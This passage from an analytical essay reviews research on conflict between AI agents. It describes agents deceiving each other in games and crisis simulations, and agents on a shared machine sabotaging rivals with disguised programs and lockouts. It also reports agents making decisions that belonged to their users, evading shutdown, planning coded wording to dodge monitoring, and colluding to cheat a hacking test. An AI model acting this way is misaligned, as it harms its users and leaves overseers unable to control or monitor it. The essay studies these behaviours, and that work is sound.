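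The foundation acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. In El Mir's groups of four with a lying player, for example, GPT-4o permanently gave up on the stag in all 27 trials. In groups of five and six it did so in only 10 of 27, so a measurement from the smaller groups would have poorly predicted its behavior in the larger ones.

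## Experiments with lying, suspicion and crisis bargaining

Chupilkin's agents attacked less often when they could send messages, but agents can also use messages to make false promises of restraint. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models break their word to one another in *When Agents Lie*. Five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces its move to the others, and then makes its actual move, which need not match the announcement. After seeing what everyone did, each agent scores the others from 1 to 5 on how reliably they follow through. Because the plan comes before the announcement, the researchers can tell whether an agent had already decided to break its word when it announced its move.

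The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that may be overcrowded | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Waiting for someone else to volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
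| Paying into a common pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Joint project limited by the laziest member | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. In the three cases where agents broke their word most often, they had almost always planned to. In the volunteering game, by contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of the times it broke its word. The models reported these plans themselves, and the prompt may have encouraged lying because it had separate questions about what an agent would do and what it would say.

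### Broken promises that deceived nobody

Counting broken announcements overstates how much the agents deceived each other. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief and the receiver then acts in a way that benefits the sender, whatever the sender intended. Two of the highest rates in the table come from broken announcements that hardly meet this definition.

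Both come from the restaurant game, a prisoner's dilemma with five players. Diners get 3 each if they all order the cheap dish and 2 each if they all order the expensive one. But any diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but then ordered the cheap one, so they cooperated almost perfectly and averaged 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one for all ten rounds. They kept lying even though their trust in each other averaged only 1.17 out of 5.

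Agents that stopped lying did not always start cooperating. In the restaurant game, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but they kept ordering the expensive dish, now usually announcing it beforehand, and still got 2 each. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.2's and Claude's agents had both nearly stopped lying by the end. By then GPT-5.2's agents were contributing almost nothing, while the average payoff for Claude's agents had risen from 5 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.5.

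The joint project is the closest of the six to an assurance game. Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains from promising high effort and then making less. All three models lied least or nearly least here, and Claude's agents kept every promise and earned the maximum of 5. GPT-5.2's agents broke few promises but averaged only 0.62. Full effort is risky because an agent that makes it loses 10 if anyone else makes none. With four partners, it is worthwhile only if each of them is at least 90% likely to make full effort too. Honest announcements can remove doubt about partners' effort only if agents announce high effort and believe one another.

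#### What the victims did next

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. The table gives their results for the restaurant game when one Llama agent announced first and its four partners ran on another model. The last row follows from the payoffs if we assume that the partners always ordered the expensive dish, which is consistent with both sides' averages.

| | With four GPT-5.2 agents | With four Claude agents |
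|---|---|---|
| Partners' rate of deception | 79% | 14% |
| Llama's average payoff | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Partners' average payoff | 2.37 | 2.62 |
| Llama's trust in its partners, first and second half | 1.2, then 1.8 | 2.1, then 3.3 |
| Rounds in which Llama ordered the cheap dish | about 31% | about 52% |

Llama did worse with the more honest partners. Shi and colleagues attribute its losses to treating announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This could explain some of Llama's results with GPT-5.2, but the Claude agents rarely deceived anyone. They mostly said they would order the expensive dish and did so, and Llama still ordered the cheap one about half the time.

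Llama's trust in partners that exploited it grew because the scores measure whether an agent does what it announces. Claude did what it announced, so it earned a better score. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, trust likewise rose from about 1.3 to 4 once both had begun to announce their defection truthfully. An agent that mistakes this reliability for peaceful intent will lower its guard against an attacker that keeps its word.

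Llama agents were exploited in other groups, but when two of them joined three GPT-5.2 agents, they averaged 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.5. Testing each model separately, or testing only one mixed group, would therefore not have shown which models would exploit which.

### Lying to keep a secret

Agents also deceive each other in ordinary work, without payoffs or instructions to compete. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company where four employees let AI agents divide up their tasks over Slack. Either Alice or Carol has to work with Bob, and both have told friends in private messages that they avoid him because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages but are instructed not to reveal anything shared privately, and another agent keeps asking them for reasons. An agent trying to protect its employee from Bob therefore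 can't be honest, keep the secret and get the work assigned all at once.

The main experiment used seven models with openly available weights. Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those deceived the others. Forty-one made false claims, for instance that their employee was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 misled by presenting something true as if it were their real reason. Twenty of the 41 recognised in their written reasoning that the claim was false, but 18 of those 20 dismissed the doubt before sending the message. An instruction never to lie made no clear difference, as about 30% of agents made false claims with or without it.

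Agents given the standard instruction to keep secrets disclosed less but deceived more often. When the prompt didn't mention confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% deceived nobody. With the standard instruction, 29% revealed it and 20% deceived nobody. A stricter instruction cut disclosure to 1% without increasing deception further.

A lie is therefore weak evidence of hostility when agents have secrets to keep. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is hostile, that hostile agents always lie, and that harmless agents lie about 79% of the time, as they did in this experiment. Catching the partner in a lie should raise that estimate only to 24%. If the agent attacked every partner it caught lying, most of its targets would be agents protecting someone.

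Alice's and Carol's agents had conflicting goals, since only one of the two employees could avoid Bob. In the 65 runs where both agents tried to secure this for their employee, one of them gave way in only 11, and the other 54 ended without a valid assignment. Across all nine models in the study, 31 of 180 agents offered the other agent a favour that no employee had agreed to, such as help with a review. An offer contributed to a concession in only one run.

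Taraz and colleagues also ran versions in which Alice and Carol had already told each other about Bob. In 105 of these runs, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. In 74 of them it made a cooperative gesture, such as offering support or declining to push Carol towards Bob. In another 26 it only urged her to take the job with him. Knowing the other side had the same fear usually softened an agent's behaviour, but some agents reasoned that protecting Alice was their only duty.

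How often a model deceived also depended on the kind of lie available. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment. But when the researchers gave it a ready-made excuse, an appointment that it could have moved, it presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 deceived in every case in the main experiment but rarely used the excuse. Taraz and colleagues caution that their rates come from one scenario and don't measure a model's general tendency to deceive. Some models also showed signs of recognising the test but still deceived.

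### Telling whom to trust

A single bad partner can ruin a group that fails to identify it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026), groups of cooperative agents managed a shared resource for all 12 rounds without overusing it. Any kind of uncooperative behaviour could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds. Defences built on language models caught some kinds of bad behaviour but largely missed others.

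Anthropic tested whether its models can work out who is lying from the evidence alone. The model plays a listener that makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of several routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report part of what is happening. One of them lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that any scout might be unreliable. But the reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict what honest scouts have seen.

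Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the bad scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule of trusting every scout and with a rule of ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the two rules, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

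The test is easier than many real cases of deception. The liar acts alone and lies at a constant rate, so it doesn't build up a good record before telling a lie that matters, as a patient attacker would. Two scouts that coordinated their lies could also turn the second rule against an honest scout by contradicting it together.

#### When the lone voice is right

In Anthropic's other experiment, listeners do worse if they believe the majority. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but individual agents also hold facts that nobody else has, and these should be enough to show which option is better. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and groups of people often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

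Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could understand the evidence once they had it. Agents in the groups may have kept decisive facts to themselves, or shared them but failed to persuade the others. More trust would help only in the second case, and the scores don't show how often each happened.

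Making agents more suspicious in general protects them from liars only by making them disbelieve honest dissenters more often. An agent with one general level of suspicion treats a lying scout and a colleague with decisive evidence alike, because each disagrees with everyone else. Suppose half of the lone dissenters an agent meets are liars and half are right, and the agent believes each dissenter with probability *s*. It then correctly judges a share 1 − *s* of the liars and a share *s* of the honest dissenters, so its average accuracy is 50% for any value of *s*.

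To do better, an agent needs to tell the two apart. In the scout test, others have seen the same thing and contradict the lie, whereas in the hidden-profile test nobody else knows anything about the decisive fact, so nobody contradicts it. An agent could therefore reject claims that others contradict and take seriously those that others merely can't confirm, though a clever liar would respond by lying only about things nobody else can see. Mythos 5's high scores on both tests suggest that a model can make some such distinction.

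People rely partly on institutions to decide whom to believe. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and that the risk of a bad reputation discourages manipulation. Agents, Anthropic says, have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". In a security dilemma, an agent that believes too much may leave itself open to an exploiter, and one that believes too little may dismiss a security seeker's assurances and attack it.

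### What defensive suspicion costs

Researchers have also tried to make agents safer by changing what they are told or remember. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemical research facility run by seven agents. An attacker takes over one of them and uses it to send malicious instructions, which the other agents may pass on until one of them sets off an explosion. The researchers tested two kinds of defence:

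- **Safety instructions**, which tell agents to beware of malicious messages.
- **"Vaccines"**, which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive version the agent remembers refusing it, and in the active version it also remembers warning the others.

They then sent the agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. Each refusal was a false alarm, and the earlier calculation of detection rates showed that false alarms can undo the benefit of catching more attacks.

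Peigné and colleagues conclude that the defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make agents less willing to collaborate, a loss they call a security tax. The figures in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* show that this loss differed between defences.

| | No explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
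| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut the rate of explosions from 23.3% to 10% with no loss of cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* adds that vaccines were better than instructions at preserving security and helpfulness together, so the tax seems to come mainly from the instructions. This fits the argument against making agents more suspicious in general. An agent told to be careful may doubt every odd request, whereas an agent with a memory of one attack can compare new messages with that example.

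Later writers have mostly accepted the trade-off without retesting it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) relies on earlier work when it calls the security tax an empirically observed trade-off, and it extends the term to monitoring and controls on coordination. The original experiments used OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current ones. The experiments also measured willingness to follow a teammate's requests, which is only part of cooperation. None of the agents could attack a teammate out of fear, so the results provide little evidence about whether a more suspicious agent would strike first.

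### Language models as heads of state

Simulated crises between states let agents do that. Researchers first ran them with much weaker models. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario presented the crisis.

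In Payne's own simulation, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move of its own and chose the move it would actually make. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

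The models often used announcements to mislead. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which made it look reliable. But it went further than it had announced 70% of the time at medium levels of escalation and 60% of the time at high levels. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it. Gemini matched its announcements only about half the time at any level. Opponents rated Gemini "not credible" 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude.

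In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one of these, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on turn 19. Just before the attack, Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's actions did not match its words, but predicted a conventional attack. A patient attacker can use this pattern to defeat an observer that relies on past behaviour, though Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned it that way.

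The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also involved different crises than the games without them. One was about fear of a first strike, and another was about the survival of a regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

#### Misreading the other side

The models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but some of their mistakes resemble those that Jervis and Butterfield found in statesmen. GPT-5.2 expected opponents to be more restrained than they were. When Claude escalated further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that it might be deliberate. GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed that its opponent reasoned the same way it did.

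Recognising a security dilemma did not reliably help a model escape it. In a game about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another game, it recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway because it thought backing down would encourage every other rival.

Accidents added to the confusion. In 86% of games, the program replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one at least once, and told only that model. A security seeker would want to explain the mistake, but in several private notes the models discussed how to profit from it. Gemini, for example, planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure the territory it had gained. Accidents also caused GPT-5.2's two all-out nuclear wars. It had chosen severe but lesser attacks or threats, and the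 program raised them to the maximum. (Payne describes these wars as its choice in some footnotes, but states clearly in the main text that they were accidents.) Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position.

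Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other highly credible, yet nuclear weapons were in use by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. But two GPT-5.2 leaders also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and the two games used different scenarios. These games are too few to show that credibility causes escalation. They fit a simpler explanation, that the outcome depends on whether a side has made its restraint or its threats believable.

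#### What role-play can show

Some of what looks like a model's character when it plays a president comes from its instructions. Payne's instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool partly repeat them. The prompt for another scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again" for the rising power, and Claude cited it as its reason for pressing its advantage. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War, and may have reproduced how strategists write about such crises.

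The game also rewarded aggression. Every match produced a winner, so a leader that kept the peace while slowly losing territory still lost. Unlike an assurance game, Payne's game had no outcome in which both leaders won, so we can't tell from his results how often fear alone would make an agent attack.

Differences between the models are more informative, since they all played from similar briefs. GPT-5.2 usually held back where Claude escalated, and the role of president alone can't explain that. The simulation is also good evidence that these models can mislead an opponent, and can build a reputation and exploit it. They would not need to control a state or an army to do the same on a computer network.

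An agent with these abilities may not use them for its own ends, but many deployed agents also follow instructions. An owner who tells an agent to protect a system by any means, and warns it that rivals are about to move, gives it much the same role as Payne gave his leaders. To separate the effect of the role from that of the model, researchers could keep the moves and payoffs the same and change only the description, casting the same agent as a president in one version and a software assistant in the other. If it attacked equally often in both, its aggression would be harder to attribute to role-play.

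## Agents in conflict on a shared computer system

Payne told his agents that they had a rival, but agents that share a computer system may have to find this out for themselves. This happened in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which three copies of one Claude model were told to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all three had administrator rights on a fourth, which held the program. Anthropic based the design on something it had seen in real deployments, and did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

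### From interference to sabotage

The shared machine needed one working version of the program, so an agent that installed its own displaced another agent's. The other agent would find its work gone and put it back, which undid the first agent's work. Although each agent had only followed orders up to this point, every model in the experiment quickly assumed that the others were getting in its way on purpose.

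The agents then began to protect their work. Some wrote programs that ran constantly and shut down any rival process they found. An agent could see its own program as a defense, but every other agent on the machine would see it as an attack. The sabotage escalated as agents disabled one another's accounts and released malicious code that could copy itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's defensive program would not shut it down, and an Opus 4.8 agent disguised its hostile program as a routine system monitor.

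The agents were wrong when they first suspected each other of sabotage, but their responses led to real sabotage. Although a file may go missing by accident, disguising a program as someone else's has to be deliberate.

Suspicion was not always the only reason for an attack. A Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access, which it called "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". Although it had guessed that the others might be legitimate, it still saw a case for doing it, weighing the harm to them against an endless exchange of deployments that would leave the system unusable.

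Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks speed made the conflict worse. A human developer in this position would message a colleague, and the dispute might take days to resolve, but agents have no such cooling-off period. Krell also warns that an outsider could start a fight without taking over any agent, by changing the shared system until an agent concludes that it is under attack. The experiment makes this plausible, because its agents inferred hostility from changes made without malice.

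### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended.

| Ending | What happened | Who chose the language |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | The winner |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | The agent that carried on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict | A human, or the agents themselves |
| Not settled | The four hours ran out | Nobody |

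Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of runs unresolved. An early lockout also settles a run, so a short conflict isn't necessarily a mild one.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counted these runs as truces. Anthropic says the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner. Mythos 5 has the skills to do so, as it scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's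 tests of cyber skills such as exploit development.

A neighbour deciding whether to trust such an agent would learn more from the share of runs that included a lockout than from the share that ended in a truce. The agents could make peace afterwards only because their actions were reversible. If the winner had deleted the others' work and its backups, it could not have restored that work.

Still, the order of events is some evidence of motive. An exploiter that had won control would keep it, whereas a security seeker could return the others' access and negotiate once it had made itself safe. The Mythos agents that did this behaved more like security seekers. But they may have discovered the others' orders only after the lockout, or been slow to apply principles they already held.

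These percentages don't measure how often agents fight in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critique of the experiment, points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination it considers rare in normal use. It therefore treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends but not how likely one is to begin. Anthropic also tested only its own models and published the results in a blog post, without a formal paper or code that others could use to repeat the work.

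### What made peace possible

In the runs that ended well, each agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. Nobody had given them a way to talk, so they left messages in files and in the notes that accompany changes to code. They apologised, removed their malicious programs, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

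An agent could have apologized whether or not it was sincere. Removing the malicious programs gave up a means of attack, but an agent that kept its administrator rights could have rebuilt them in minutes. Each agent therefore had to believe the explanation as well as see the clean-up.

Agents may also fail to finish the clean-up. *CLASHarness* (2026) is a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers. To pass a task, an agent has to reject false claims from its peers, find out the true state of the system, correct it and hand over properly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 66.8% of the individual checks, but it completed only 18.6% of the hard tasks. It often stopped before releasing shared locks or passing on the remaining work. After a truce, a forgotten lock or a guard program still running could look like a breach and restart the fight.

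The peers in that benchmark do make false claims, so an agent has to be suspicious to pass. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent had to recognize that its suspicions were mistaken. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, much as Anthropic's models could catch a lying scout and still ignore a colleague who was right.

Anthropic suspects that two abilities separated the models. The first is reasoning about what other agents know and want, and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating, citing their instructions. The second is knowing when to stop and ask. Users want agents that can get past obstacles without help, but an agent that works this way may treat a colleague as another obstacle. More reasoning may not be enough to fix either problem. On *CLASHarness*, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high improved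 its result by only 1.7 percentage points.

Training may matter more. A reader who shared the experiment on the forum LessWrong guessed that Anthropic had deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate, but had no direct evidence. In one documented case, training had the opposite effect. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business competition, and Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help it resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which suggests that teaching an agent to guard against exploitation can lead it to exploit others. It is unknown whether the change also made Opus 4.8 quicker to settle its conflicts.

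### What a truce can cost the principals

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing how well the program performed in each language and agreeing to keep the winner. In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win when it considered how to set the rules. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a measure that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

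The choice of test largely decided the winner. A speed contest favors Rust, but the owners might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain. The losing agents could have asked for a different measure or insisted that somebody else set one. Their readiness to accept a reasonable-sounding proposal prevented a conflict, but an exploiter could take advantage of that readiness.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that such a truce succeeds while the delegation fails, because the agents bargain away what two of the three users wanted. But the program could end up in only one language, so two users were going to be disappointed anyway. The better objection is that the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. The users keep that choice when a truce ends with a call for human help, but not when the agents settle the matter with a contest,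 which the users may not hear about until the work is finished. Anthropic counts both outcomes as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the users stayed in charge.

Anthropic sees the contests as a sign that more autonomy for agents means less human oversight. The critique recommends setting certain rules that agents can't renegotiate. Someone other than the agents should decide who may change a goal, who may stop the work, and whether the finished work is what the user asked for. If a person or program with real control had chosen one language before the work started, the agents would have had nothing to fight over.

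### Was it a security dilemma?

Two of the security specialists quoted by TechRadar explain such fights differently, and only one of the explanations depends on a misunderstanding. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security says two agents could cause an incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, says conflict is a foreseeable outcome when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act.

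Fowler's explanation fits much of what happened, because the agents misread one another's motives, their guards worked as weapons, and whichever agent moved first could remove the others' rights. The situation was an extreme form of Jervis's doubly dangerous world, since even doing the assigned job damaged a neighbour's work. In many runs the fighting stopped once the agents understood each other, as the spiral model predicts.

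The assignment itself supports Sehgal's explanation. Even with perfect information, the three agents would have had incompatible orders, just as Japan and the United States would have had incompatible aims in the 1930s. An agent that cared only about its own language had a reason to lock the others out even if it was certain they would never attack.

A simple calculation shows how the two explanations can fit together. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 9 to having its own version running at the end. If none of the three agents attacks, each has a one-in-three chance of this outcome, for an expected value of 3. If the agent locks out the other two, it gets the full 9, minus whatever weight it gives to the harm it does them.

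| How the agent sees the others | Weight it gives to harming them | Value of a lockout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As obstacles | 0 | 9 | Attack |
| As saboteurs | 2 | 7 | Attack |
| As colleagues with different orders | 8 | 1 | Restraint |

An agent that sees only obstacles is an exploiter. The other two rows could describe the same agent before and after it learns the truth. In the earlier models, mistrust made an agent think it was more likely to be attacked. Here it also raises the payoff from attacking, because harming a saboteur seems less bad than harming a colleague. This would explain how a conflict could end even though the agents' goals remained just as incompatible.

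The incompatibility was also the same for every model, so it can't explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 usually didn't. The difference must come from how the models read the situation or how literally they took their orders.

Fear poorly explains how far many agents went without asking anyone. An agent had good reason to call a human whether the others were colleagues or intruders, since only the users could say which language they wanted, and they needed to know about any break-in. Fear could justify at most a temporary lockout while the agent waited for an answer. Krell says the agents did not report their hostile acts to their operators afterwards. This can't be true of every run, since many truces included a confession and a request for help, but those came after the sabotage.

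The failure to ask looks more like what Anderson calls overeagerness. He expects that as training pushes agents harder to finish their tasks, increasingly subtle mistakes could cause conflict, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

The experiment is therefore best described as a real conflict of interest that the agents made much worse by misreading one another. It shows that language models can fall into the spiral that Jervis describes, but not that they would do so if they had nothing to fight about, which is the condition for a security dilemma in the strict sense.

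### The missing comparison

To find that out, researchers would have to give the agents compatible tasks and leave them just as ignorant of each other. For example, each agent could convert a different part of the program, but testing any part would require restarting the shared machine, which would interrupt the other two. All three could finish if they put up with the interruptions. Anthropic has not reported such an experiment. A full test would also vary what the agents know.

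| | Agents don't know of one another | Agents know one another's orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradictory tasks** | Anthropic's experiment, where opposed goals and misread motives both play a part | Fights here would come mostly from the opposed goals |
| **Compatible tasks** | If fights are common here but not in the next cell, misread motives cause them | Fights here would need another explanation, such as overeagerness |

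The last cell is necessary because agents sometimes work against each other for no evident reason. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight language models needed information held by other agents to complete their tasks. Sharing it had no downside, and their instructions were to maximise the whole group's success. Some models still withheld useful information, though they gained nothing by it. So if agents with compatible tasks did fight, fear would not necessarily be the reason.

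In *Worse Together*, the nearest follow-up so far, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and had the users' requests compete for a shared resource in ways that left room for compromise. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 simulated researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and any agent could stop another's job. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did, so not every model attacks when it can. However, a Claude model decided what counted as consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human judgement.

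These takeovers may have had little to do with greed or fear. Runs with takeovers usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without them, which suggests that the agents were often clearing minor jobs to make room for important ones. The owners of the minor jobs might still object. These agents could look one another up and exchange messages, so the study can't show how a lack of information about one another would affect their behavior.

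It does suggest ways to prevent a fight over something that only one party can have. In another setting, four agents each wanted to get a correction into a software release, but there wasn't time for all four. Left to themselves, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a single agent that served all four users. The teams reached 97% when the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a lead agent rule out the lowest-priority correction. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead agent, as long as they knew the order. A similar ruling on which language came first might have prevented much of the fighting in Anthropic's experiment.

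The critique of that experiment is that naming one agent as leader does little unless the leader has real control. Its evidence is that Anthropic's game-building teams did no better with a nominal chief executive. But Paliskara and colleagues found that when the Claude agents shared the computing budget, teams of every size did better with a lead that could only give advice than with no lead. They caution that agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have no leader.

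Letting agents message each other doesn't always help either. In the computing budget task, teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best possible result with messages and 7% without them. But when agents booked urgent appointments at a clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Those agents shared the patients' notes, which already contained much of what they needed to tell one another.

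Agents also often fail to see messages in time to act on them. When the agents placed group orders and bookings, one user always had a special request. In at least 94% of the runs with a completed order, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47% to 67% of those runs. House rules against overriding other users' choices helped somewhat, but the agents still overrode them. A platform check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again. A platform could require the same kind of check before any command that removes another agent's access, which would give agents some of the cooling-off period that Krell finds missing.

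## What deployed agents have done so far

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, published in June, reports one unstaged conflict among the company's own agents, which its monitoring found during internal use of Mythos 5. A flaw in the program that launched copies of the model to solve mathematics problems sometimes started several in the same directory. These copies shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of them shut down the agents they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. They gave new processes disguised names, launched decoys, and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates.

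These are much the same tactics as in Anthropic's contradictory-task experiment, but here nobody had given the agents incompatible orders. With separate directories, they would probably have left each other alone. This case is therefore closer to the missing experiment with compatible tasks, though not identical to it. An agent that shut down the others got more of the shared request limit, so it had a motive besides fear. Anthropic doesn't say which agent acted first or why. The conflict may have started when an agent found what looked like a second copy of its own program, took it for a leftover and removed it. The agent that lost its process would still have had reason to defend itself.

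Some of the agents under attack wrongly blamed a safety filter. They concluded that it was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and killing their processes, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". If this had worked, people would have found their reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic observed one such fight, in which agents killed each other's processes, and calls this behaviour very rare. The more common kinds of misbehaviour it lists each appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). The monitored traffic includes both ordinary work and evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't say which the mathematics problems belonged to, so the clearest case of conflict outside the laboratory may have happened during a test. The monitoring results for two later models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, include no similar fight.

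### Agents that trusted their peers too readily

In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents trusted each other too much. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and together they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson, drawing on an August talk by OpenAI researchers, says the agents began to call themselves a swarm. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The writer Venkatesh Rao, citing OpenAI's timeline, says more than fifty agents found the main message board within hours of its creation and sent over a thousand messages.

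Each of these agents had met strangers whose intentions it could not check. A security dilemma should make agents wary in that situation, but these agents used methods the strangers had posted, and at least one recorded that it had left its own task to help the group. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

OpenAI thinks its training played an important part. It had trained agents as subagents, which carry out orders from a coordinating agent, and this may have taught them to defer to other agents in general. Anderson adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents that met there were all looking for the answers to their test, and one agent's success didn't hurt the others. They had little reason to fear each other, so the incident doesn't show how the same agents would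 behave if they were competing for something scarce.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a milder case the day before OpenAI's talk. Anderson writes that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* explains that the researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute found no resulting harm.

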